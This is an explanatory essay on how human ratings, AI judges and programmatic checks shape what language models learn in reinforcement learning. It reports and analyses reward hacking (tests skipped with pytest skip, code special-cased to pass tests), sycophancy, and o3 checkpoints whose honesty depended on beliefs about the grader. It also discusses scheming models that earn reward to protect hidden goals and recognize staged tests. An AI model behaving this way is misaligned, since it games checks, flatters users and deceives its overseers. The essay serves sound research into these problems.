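# What human ratings, AI judges and programmatic checks each predict about the values a model learns

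## Three sources of reward and what it means for a model to learn a value

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, something scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores, or rewards, come from three main sources: people who compare responses and pick the better one, other AI models that judge responses against written instructions, and programs that check whether an answer is correct.

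Many researchers expect each source of reward to have its own side effect. Human approval might teach flattery. An AI judge might have blind spots that the model learns to exploit, or leanings that the model picks up. A program might leave the model indifferent to everything the program does not check. Testing these expectations requires being clear about what "learning a value" means, because a model can do the rewarded thing for more than one reason.

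### From pretraining to reward

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters until it predicts an enormous body of text well, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. The output begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Given the same opening, Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

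The later stages of training usually start with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and then move on to reward training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The *base policy* is the same model just before a given stage of reward training, so it may be a raw pretrained network or one that has already had several rounds of training. The *grader* is whatever supplies the reward.

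In each round of training, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and the grader scores each one. For each response, the algorithm computes the parameter change that would make it more probable, then scales that change by the response's advantage A, which is its score relative to the average. The update is proportional to A · ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces response y to prompt x. This makes a response more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. Developers repeat this over thousands or millions of batches. Many also add a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. With that penalty, the ideal end product is the starting model with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

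Reinforcement can only work on responses that the policy already produces sometimes. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, the scores do not differ and the update is zero, so many teams keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. The formula also has no term for why the model produced a response. It reinforces a right answer equally whether the model reached it for a good or bad reason, along with any reasoning written before the answer.

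### What each source captures and misses

Raters disagree about what three points out of five means, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out, so developers usually ask people which of two responses is better. A single human comparison costs a dollar or more, far too much for a person to grade every response in a long run. Developers therefore fit a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer, and train the policy against its predictions. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

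P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater picks the first response depends only on how far its score exceeds the second's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of −14.5 means little unless it is compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

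Human comparisons cover almost anything a reader can notice, including tone, clarity and tact. They miss what a rater cannot tell from reading, such as whether a plausible claim is false. They also don't record why the rater preferred one response. Wang and colleagues observe that the most upvoted comment in some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct, but the votes alone don't show which quality people preferred. The reward model must therefore infer which features led to the preference, and it can pick up the wrong ones, such as length or agreement with the user's beliefs.

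An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to score responses. Under one widely used prompt, the judge is supposed to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the length and order of the answers. Other developers write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for the judge to check one at a time. Lambert gives an example for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion is that the response names exactly five, which is nearly as easy to check as arithmetic. Another is that it conveys intrigue, which requires much more judgment. In *constitutional feedback*, the judge applies a general set of written principles instead of criteria written for each prompt.

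AI judgments cost less than a cent each, so they can cover far more responses than people can, and written criteria make the intended standard explicit. But the criteria can leave things out, and the judge can make mistakes. Language models are inconsistent evaluators and tend to rate their own outputs above those of other models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has a lot of noise and little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. The difference matters for training because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while consistent errors add up. The rule seems to understate human bias, though, since people's preference for long answers, or for answers that agree with the user, isn't random either.

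The third source, a *programmatic verifier*, checks whether a response is correct, regardless of its style. When a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it gets a reward of 1 if a short program extracts 77 from its response and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier is typically a set of unit tests, which run the submitted function and compare its output with known results. In Lambert's example, the tests run a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and give full reward if all three outputs match.

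Wang and colleagues describe verifiers as having high precision and low recall, meaning that they seldom reward a wrong answer but sometimes reject a right one, such as "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours". The precision applies only to what the program checks. A function that stored only the three tested Fibonacci values would pass Lambert's tests and fail on nearly every other input. A response that ends in 77 earns the same reward whether its reasoning is muddled or clear, and even if it is rude. Programs also need a checkable outcome, which restricts them mostly to mathematics, code and precise formatting instructions.

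### One behavior, several motives

The standard example of a correct reward teaching the wrong thing comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The player starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agents became good at dodging enemies, clearing obstacles and getting the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still played competently but generally ran past it to the end of the level.

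The reward was for getting the coin, but on every training level "go right" earned exactly the same reward as "get the coin". The reward therefore could not favor either goal, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. The agent's behavior when the coin was moved also fits "head for the tall wall", so Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments before they settled on "go right".

Success rates can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, an agent with the same kind of training collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline that just cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.5%. The agent therefore probably collected most of its coins by accident. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that their agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so,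 the agent never weighed the coin against the right-hand wall. "Motive" here means whatever inside the network selects the behavior, which need not involve anything like deliberation.

In CoinRun, results improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In the *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Variety helps because it produces levels on which the two goals earn different rewards.

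Language models raise a harder version of the problem. Suppose a chatbot gives honest answers in training and the grader rewards them. The model may have acquired a disposition toward honesty or toward whatever the grader rewards. More varied prompts will not distinguish the two as long as the grader keeps rewarding honesty, because both dispositions then produce the same answers. A test equivalent to moving the coin requires a case where what the grader rewards differs from what the designers intended.

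### Reward hacking, reward-seeking and learned values

*Reward hacking* is behavior that gets high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Reward-seeking* is the motive of a model whose beliefs about what the grader rewards determine its behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and context. A model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat, yet reason explicitly about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training. Their definition covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. It excludes models that get high reward without representing a grader.

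Either can occur without the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by the same team, gives the example of a coding model that always adds the line `pytest.mark.skip` to difficult tests. The line makes Python's test runner skip the test, so the test cannot fail. If this earned reward a few times early on, reinforcement could have made it automatic. Such a model hacks its reward without any beliefs about graders, and it would presumably keep skipping tests in a private project that nobody scores.

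A model that seeks reward without hacking looks well behaved. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The first copy was trained on invented documents that described a grader that rewards honesty and an OpenAI leadership that prefers task completion. The second copy's documents swapped those preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy broke its promise 9% of the time and the second 87%. The comparison shows that the first copy's honesty depended heavily on a belief about grading, whereas someone who watched only that copy would have seen a mostly honest model that wasn't hacking. At an earlier checkpoint the rates were 24% and 40%, so the dependence seems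 to have grown during training. The released o3 is a different model from these checkpoints, so the numbers do not carry over to it directly.

A *learned value* is a disposition that keeps steering behavior in new situations, including ungraded ones. By this definition, the CoinRun agent learned a value, though not the one its designers intended. The test-skipping reflex would also count if it carried over to ungraded work. The checkpoint's honesty mostly doesn't count, because the model stopped being honest once it believed that the grader rewarded something else.

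For every prediction about what a source of reward teaches, we can therefore ask whether the behavior appears and whether it persists when the grader changes or is absent. Only the answer to the second question is evidence about values. The behavior can still matter a good deal by itself, since a flattering chatbot misleads its users whatever the reason for its flattery.

The second question is also much harder to test than it looks, because the model's belief about grading is what matters, and a model can mistake an ungraded conversation for a test. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript, chosen as a striking example, in which a model sides with users over the grader's stated preference because it expects graders to reward siding with users.

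A deployed model's behavior by itself rarely shows which kind of reward, if any, caused it, because most deployed models have probably been trained with all three. Wang and colleagues report that recent general-purpose models with open weights, which anyone can download, are trained on both human feedback and verifiable rewards. Lambert describes AI feedback as now a default method that has not displaced human data, and notes that NVIDIA combines the two in its own models. The leading companies do not publish complete recipes, and the order of the training stages varies between developers. Flattery in a chatbot might come from human raters who liked agreement, from an AI judge that scored warmth as helpfulness, or from the pretraining text.

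## The view that each source of reward leaves its own mark

The simplest explanation for a fault in a trained model is that the grader rewarded it. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the score is the only information about a response's quality that the update uses. If a grader regularly overrates some kind of bad response, the model will produce more of it. People, AI judges and programs overrate different things, so the models they grade should end up with different faults.

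This argument holds even if graders are rarely wrong, as long as their errors are consistent. Consistent errors probably matter more as training goes on. Early on, the policy's responses vary widely in real quality, and most of the differences in score reflect that. Once nearly all the responses are competent, the grader's mistakes account for a larger share of the remaining differences in score.

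### What each grader can and cannot detect

A person who reads a response notices whether it is warm, confident and agreeable, but often cannot tell whether it is true. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model produces one answer that corrects the user and another that agrees. A rater who doesn't know the subject can't see that the correction is better, and finds the agreement more pleasant to read. Over many comparisons, agreement earns extra reward. So does anything else that impresses a reader without improving the answer, such as unjustified confidence. People who hold this view therefore predict that human ratings teach sycophancy, and approval-seeking more broadly.

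An AI judge applies written criteria, so pleasantness should count for less unless the criteria mention it. But the judge can only assess whether an answer appears to meet the criteria, and an answer that uses the rubric's vocabulary may appear to meet them when it doesn't. Because the same judge usually grades the whole training run, a phrase that gets undeserved credit once will probably get it thousands of times. This is why people expect policies to learn to exploit their judges.

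On this view, a model inherits values from its AI judge because the judging criteria have gaps. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) points out that an instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. The judge's decisions will follow the leanings it acquired in its own training, and the policy earns reward by matching them.

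Flattery and rubric vocabulary don't affect whether a response passes a test suite. Any two responses that pass earn the same reward, however much they differ in other ways. On this view, training on programmatic checks should therefore favor passing responses without favoring any of them over the others.

These predictions all assume that the policy already produces the fault sometimes, and they should weaken as graders improve. Mu and colleagues checked their AI graders against hand-labeled examples. The smallest grader correctly judged 44% of simple statements about a response, such as "it contains an apology", and the largest judged 94% correctly.

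### Developers who changed the grader to remove a fault

Several developers have acted on this reasoning. An early Anthropic assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and one objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. They kept human ratings for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they had a language model compare responses using 16 written principles. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive.

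With too much training, though, the new assistant could develop new faults. It became harsh in response to harmful requests, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. This fits the view that a model's faults depend on its grader, but the comparison doesn't isolate the grader's effect. Before its reward training, the new assistant had learned to imitate revised answers that were rarely evasive, so some of the improvement may come from that earlier stage.

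At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues found that annotators with vague instructions fell back on their own assumptions. When ranking replies about self-harm, some favored those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The researchers broke the behavior they wanted into short statements that a language model could check, and added the resulting score to the ordinary reward. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, a model trained this way scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings. A baseline trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, which was also higher than the model trained on human safety ratings.

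The Chinese developer DeepSeek preferred programmatic checks because policies exploit learned graders. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checks as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks. The last stage of R1's training also covered general conversation, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps because longer use might lead to reward hacking. Programmatic checks also had a side effect in R1-Zero, a version rewarded only for correct final answers and proper formatting. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which neither check penalized.

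Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a theoretical argument for the same choices. They treat sycophancy as a feature of human preferences that a perfect reward model would reproduce, and take this as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models. If a verifier showed a similar bias, they would call it a "specification failure", since a correct specification would distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. That is true by definition, but it makes verifiers sound safer than they are, because a complete specification is hard to write.

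### The ideal trained policy

Shapira and colleagues make the argument exact for an idealized kind of training, in which the policy can take any form and the optimization is perfect. For each prompt x, training picks the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy π_base. It is the average of log(π / π_base) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only if the two policies match. The number β sets the optimization pressure. A large β makes the penalty for drifting small, so the policy moves further in pursuit of reward. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse.)

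The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of e^(β r(x, y)) over the base policy's responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, take each response's base probability, multiply it by the exponential of beta times its reward, and rescale. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof. The objective equals (1/β) · log Z minus (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*), and only the second part depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), it is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language model researchers then largely rediscovered it.

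For any two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels out:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_base(y₁) / π_base(y₂)] · e^(β (r₁ − r₂)).

The ratio after training depends only on the ratio before training and the gap in reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if the rewards are equal, the ratio doesn't change, whatever the value of β.

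Shapira and colleagues use the formula to work out when a trait becomes more common. Let g be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's share after training is the base policy's average of g · e^(βr), divided by Z. Its share before training is just the average of g. Subtracting one from the other gives

share after − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance runs over the base policy's responses. A trait therefore grows exactly when it goes with high reward among the responses that the base policy already produces. What the grader thinks of the trait in isolation doesn't matter. Raters might dislike flattery, but if the policy's flattering answers also happen to be its clearest ones, flattery can still grow.

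For a yes-or-no trait, the right-hand side equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where p is the share of the base policy's responses that have the trait, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among responses with the trait, and m₀ is the same average among responses without it. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the base policy almost always or almost never shows the trait. A model that reliably corrects a particular false belief will therefore hardly change, even if the reward favors agreement.

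Under weak pressure, only average rewards matter, so the trait grows if responses with it earn more on average. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose responses without a trait all earn 0.5, while 90% of responses with it earn 0.4 and the other 10% earn 1. Responses with the trait then earn less on average, at 0.46. The trait shrinks at β = 1 but grows at β = 5, because the rare high scores dominate m₁. Strong pressure can therefore promote a trait even when the grader correctly scores it lower on average.

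### A worked example

In this invented example, a user asks for help with a broken program and gives a wrong explanation of the bug. The base policy produces four types of response. It fixes the real bug 40% of the time and agrees with the user's mistaken explanation 30% of the time. Another 20% of its responses contain no working fix but many phrases a rubric might look for, such as "considering edge cases". In the remaining 10%, it writes code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The table shows the reward each grader gives to each type and the resulting share of responses at β = 5.

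| Response type | Base share | Human raters: reward, new share | AI judge: reward, new share | Tests: reward, new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 40% | 0.6, 26% | 0.7, 38% | 1, 79% |
| Agreement with the user's error | 30% | 0.8, 54% | 0.4, 6% | 0, 0% |
| Answer padded with rubric phrases | 20% | 0.6, 13% | 0.9, 52% | 0, 0% |
| Code special-cased to the tests | 10% | 0.6, 7% | 0.5, 4% | 1, 20% |

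For the human raters, a reward of 0.6 gives a weight of e³, or about 20.1, and a reward of 0.8 gives e⁴, or about 54.6. Multiplying the base shares by these weights gives 8.0, 16.4, 4.0 and 2.0, which add up to 30.4. Agreement's share rises from 30% to 16.4 / 30.4, or about 54%. The covariance identity gives the same increase, since 0.3 × 0.7 × (54.6 − 20.1) / 30.4 is about 0.24.

Honest fixes fall from 40% to 26% in this case only because the raters give agreement 0.2 more reward. They score honest fixes no lower than padding or special-casing. The AI judge nearly eliminates agreement, but padding replaces it. The rewards here were chosen to match the predictions, so the table illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that real graders score this way.

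The tests remove both agreement and padding. Honest fixes and special-cased code earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 4 to 1, as in the base policy. Indifference here means only that this ratio doesn't change. The share of special-cased code still doubles, from 10% to 20%, because it passes the tests while agreeing and padded responses fail.

### When unchecked traits decay

Training need not erode an unchecked trait unless the trait lowers reward. In the example, honest fixes earn as much as special-casing, so training leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Suppose instead that the tests give partial credit and every honest fix fails one test in five, perhaps on an unusual input, while the special-cased code still passes them all. Honest fixes then earn 0.8, and the split becomes about 59% honest fixes to 40% special-casing. Above a β of about 7, special-casing becomes more common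 than honest fixes.

A β of 5 is also very low. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a drift penalty weight of 0.001, which corresponds to a β of 1,000, and the researchers loosened the constraint further by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at this setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two otherwise equally likely responses makes the higher-reward one more than 10⁴³ times as likely in the ideal policy. Real training stops well short of that ideal, but the calculation shows how a small, consistent error in the grader could determine the outcome.

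Some theorists argue that agents normally neglect whatever their reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent whose reward covers only some of the things people care about. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, everything left out of the reward falls to its lowest possible level. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion by adapting a classic economic model of employees who neglect duties that their employer cannot measure. In their model, an agent with limited effort puts too little into whatever its evaluation misses. This happens whether the evaluation comes from people, AI judges or programs, so the type of grader affects only which things the agent neglects.

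Both results assume that all good qualities compete for a limited resource, so a model gets less reward whenever it uses some of that resource on an unrewarded quality. The assumption seems reasonable for a careful explanation, which uses up tokens, but much less so for a polite tone. Keeping to one language may be a quality that lowers reward only a little. When DeepSeek's researchers added a reward for keeping the model's reasoning in one language, its performance dropped slightly, which suggests that mixing languages had been mildly useful.

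Actual training can also change the 4-to-1 ratio without any difference in reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that with pass-or-fail rewards, every mixture of passing responses earns a perfect score. Only the penalty for drifting from the base policy favors one mixture over another, and some teams leave that penalty out. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that under plain reward maximization, the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes becomes even more common, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more. In the example, this would favor honest fixes, though it would favor special-casing if that had started out more common.

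The penalty doesn't always prevent this. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families with verifiable rewards and five common recipes, two of which included a penalty for drifting. Accuracy eventually collapsed under all five, which the researchers attribute to policies concentrating on a single way of solving each problem. So even if a program scores two kinds of passing response equally, that doesn't guarantee the model will keep producing both.

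### What the formula leaves out

The formula, like the update rule behind it, does not describe the model's motive. In the example, the formula fits equally well whether the model that agrees with users 54% of the time simply echoes whatever the prompt asserts or acts on a belief about what raters reward.

The formula also applies to one prompt at a time. It gives the best distribution of responses to a prompt that appears in training, but implies nothing about prompts that don't. How a policy responds to those depends on how the network generalizes, which the idealization leaves out. The strongest mathematical support for the view that graders leave their mark therefore supports only a claim about behavior under training conditions. Extending that claim to values requires assuming that the network generalizes from the rewarded behavior in the obvious way. The CoinRun agents, which learned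 to run right instead of collecting the coin, show that this assumption can be false.

Wang and Huang have to add this missing piece to their model separately, as a number between 0 and 1 for how far an agent's behavior follows its evaluation rather than the designers' actual goals. They propose to estimate it by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. The reward alone doesn't determine that number. Two models could have the same grader and the same rate of flattery in training, but one might stop flattering once it believed that a test suite had replaced the raters.

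## The view that every source of reward teaches a model to track its grader

Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable model trained with many graders to learn to do whatever its current grader rewards. People, AI judges and programs would then produce different faults but the same motive. A model that stops flattering when a test suite replaces its human raters was flattering them only to earn reward, and it will find another way to earn reward from the tests.

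### The training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that trains one model on a wide range of tasks until it can do scientific research by itself. The rewards come from human judgments, game engines and the outputs of other models. Cotra expects such a model to understand its own training (*situational awareness*) at least as well as an English student understands how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

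Graders make systematic mistakes, and a model that understands those mistakes can get more reward than an honest one. Cotra therefore expects training to favor *playing the training game*, which means making behavior look as good as possible to the graders and knowingly disregarding the designers' intent whenever it conflicts with reward.

According to this argument, fixing a fault in the grader mostly changes which faults the model can exploit. If the developer hires more careful evaluators, the model gains by finding out what they overlook. If the developer penalizes misbehavior in staged situations, the model gains by learning to recognize those situations. Plain honesty could earn as much reward as seeking the highest rating only if the model never met a training case in which it could tell that dishonesty would earn more. Cotra considers the reply that honesty might come more naturally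 to a neural network, but thinks it dangerous to rely on. The argument also assumes that the developer takes only basic precautions. Cotra offers this assumption as a starting point for discussion, not as a forecast.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two motives that Cotra's definition combines. One engineer tries to build the widgets the company wants, while another tries to get good performance reviews. Both may get excellent reviews, but only the second would exploit a careless reviewer. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* resembles the second engineer and values good reviews for their own sake. The episode is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to care about the consequences of its actions.

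Carlsmith accepts that training with reward doesn't by itself make reward the model's goal. But many other goals are easier to train away than one very close to reward. A model driven by curiosity loses reward once developers put it somewhere that exploring isn't rewarded, and training then weakens the curiosity. A goal very close to reward rarely conflicts with getting reward, so training rarely weakens it in this way.

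Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to a change of grader. A model trained in 2023 might learn to satisfy the graders of 2023, or to satisfy whichever graders are currently in use. The two motives produce the same behavior until the graders change. If they change in 2024 and training continues, a model that still aims at the old graders loses reward, and training alters it. Carlsmith therefore thinks the second motive is more likely, though he calls the whole subject extremely messy. If the graders stayed the same throughout training, this argument would not favor either motive.

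### A causal graph for a coding agent

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general method. It treats a model's behavior as the combined result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the network that influence what the model does. Training gives a pattern more influence when the behavior it causes earns reward. A *motivation* is a pattern that predicts which actions will lead to some outcome X and makes the model more likely to take them.

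Their example is a coding agent whose reward for each task is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The main causal chain runs:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-run effects on the world.

"Influence in deployment" means that the pattern still shapes the model's behavior once people are using the model. To estimate how strongly training favors a motive, we place its target on the graph, work out what a competent model with that motive would do in training, and follow the arrows to see how much those actions increase the motive's influence.

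A model that aims only to pass the correct tests does well, but it loses reward whenever a test is wrong or the reward model favors something else. A model that aims at reward avoids this loss, and so does a model that wants to fill the world with paperclips (the field's standard example of an arbitrary goal), if it plans well. It can make more paperclips if its goal survives training, so it earns full reward during training to protect that goal.

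Mallen and Shlegeris summarize the rule as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". This requires the correlation to persist when the model pursues the correlate. Suppose the model wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Training favors this motive if the model can only get a high number by passing tests. But if the model can edit the file directly, doing so doesn't change the reward used in training, so the motive gains no influence from the edit.

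Three families of motives earn the maximum in this graph:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence in deployment itself, or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- *Schemers* aim at something after it in the chain, such as long-run power, and seek reward as a means.
- *Kludges*, or patchworks, combine narrower motives that together produce the best-scoring behavior. One part might satisfy test suites while another pleases the reward model.

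The motives developers intend usually earn less than the maximum reward. If disobeying an instruction sometimes earns more reward than following it, training pushes somewhat against following instructions. Training can still produce a mostly obedient model, because it rarely maximizes reward completely.

### Why variety might favor one general motive

All three families produce the same behavior in training, so the reward doesn't favor one over another. The argument for a general motive concerns what happens when the model meets something new. Suppose an agent has learned habits for passing tests, and its developers add customer-service tasks that an AI judge scores against a rubric. None of the old habits fits. If the model can work out what the judge is likely to reward, that reasoning earns a high score and training reinforces it. Reasoning about what scores well gains influence in every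 kind of task, whereas each narrow habit gains influence only in its own. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to pretraining, where a model learns general patterns of language because they help to predict far more text than any memorized passage does.

The same argument can support the opposite conclusion if developers use only a few kinds of reward, such as one reward model and some test suites. A model could then earn the maximum reward with a separate motive for each kind, and would never need a general one. It might try to please readers in conversation and satisfy tests in code, much as the source-specific view predicts. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an experimental model from Anthropic that exploits its reward in coding tasks but behaves well in chat. Rubrics written separately for each prompt may add the missing variety, since each is in effect a slightly different grader.

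*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to ask how much variety is enough. It sorts responses into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. In a given environment (a type of task with its own way of earning reward), the average reward is

J = p · s_R + (1 − p) · s_L,

where p is the share of responses that involve such reasoning, s_R is the average reward of those responses, and s_L is the average reward of the rest. The letter L stands for "local", because responses without such reasoning rely on skills specific to the environment. If training follows the slope of J, the push on the log-odds of p is proportional to p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L).

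The factor p(1 − p) makes reward-seeking slow to start. Suppose reasoning about the reward raises the average reward from 0.4 to 0.8. If the model does this in only one response in a thousand, the push toward doing it more often is about 250 times weaker than if it did so in half of its responses. Meanwhile, the model practices the local skill in nearly every response. In a single environment, the local skill can therefore catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, unless the local skill improves slowly or the reward-seeking skill improves very fast.

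Training on more environments can change the outcome if the habit of reasoning about reward carries over between them. Each environment then strengthens the habit a little, and the gains add up, while the model has to learn most local skills afresh. In the simulations, reward-seeking prevails once the number of environments passes a threshold, which rises as the starting value of p falls. Every tenfold drop in that starting value multiplies the threshold by about the same factor.

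This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it transfers at least as well as the skills it competes with. A reader of the post objected that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The toy model also assumes that practice without reward reasoning does not improve performance with it. According to the post, relaxing that assumption would make reward-seeking more likely. The post proposes experiments on real language models to measure these quantities.

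The toy model counts environments, not graders. A thousand mathematics problems with one answer checker may all reward the same thing, so the single goal of getting the right answer would work for all of them. The important factor is probably how often the trained model has to behave differently to earn reward.

### What happens when the grader changes

The tracking view and the source-specific view can predict the same behavior in training, since a reward-seeking model would show whichever fault its current grader rewards. They differ in what they predict next. The table shows what each motive implies for a model that has learned to agree with users in conversation.

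| Motive | A test suite replaces the raters, and the model knows it | The model believes that nobody is grading it |
|---|---|---|
| Patchwork with a habit of agreeing in conversation | Keeps agreeing until further training changes the habit | Keeps agreeing |
| Reward-seeking | Switches to passing the tests | Unclear; may act as if it were still in training |
| Scheming | Switches, as long as good scores serve its long-run goal | May pursue its long-run goal directly |

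*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicts that the switch could be very fast. A model that already aims at reward only needs to update its beliefs about what earns it, which might take very little training. If the model has learned to trust its developers' descriptions of the reward, a sentence in the prompt might be enough. A model with a patchwork of separate habits would need new training for each one. The late o3 checkpoints behaved more like the reward-seeking model in the test where their honesty depended on what invented documents said about the grader.

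The right-hand column of the table is less useful as a test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that some reward-seekers might act on the possibility that they are in training, no matter how strong the evidence is that they aren't. Such a model would keep flattering people in private conversations, which an observer could easily mistake for a learned value. Changing which behavior the model expects to earn reward gives a clearer result than trying to convince it that no reward exists.

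On the tracking view, as in Wang and Huang's model of limited effort, indifference to unchecked behavior is a problem with every kind of grader. With a pure fitness-seeker, "you get exactly what you measure". Poor unchecked work is only weak evidence of fitness-seeking because, as Redwood Research notes, a model might lack the skill for such work, having never got feedback on it.

A mistaken belief could also look like reward-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that when a flawed test rewards special-cased code, training might teach a model that its developers want such code. A model that writes it to be helpful should stop if the developers convince it that they want something else, whereas a reward-seeker should stop only if it expects that the grader won't reward special-casing.

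### From reward-seeking to fitness-seeking

Reward is only one of several goals closely tied to a model being selected in training, and *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the case for reward-seeking supports the others about equally well. Like reward, each is a single goal that applies in every context. None requires the extra step of reasoning that a schemer needs, from a distant goal to the value of a good score. Training rarely exercises the part of that reasoning that would lead a schemer to stop seeking reward, so that part might disappear.

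One neighbor aims at whatever strengthens its current action. Reinforcement learning usually strengthens the action at time t according to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. Language models usually get one reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, and a model that seeks return behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the whole task. The two separate only if different actions get different rewards.

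Another type similar to the reward-seeker, the *deployment influence-seeker*, aims to be the pattern that shapes the model's behavior after release, even if that means getting less reward. Developers could distinguish the two with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer high reward for harmful behavior. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to remove the tendency, while an influence-seeker would refuse in order to avoid detection. Replacing the raters with a test suite would redirect an influence-seeker only if it expected the new scores to affect its chances of staying in use.

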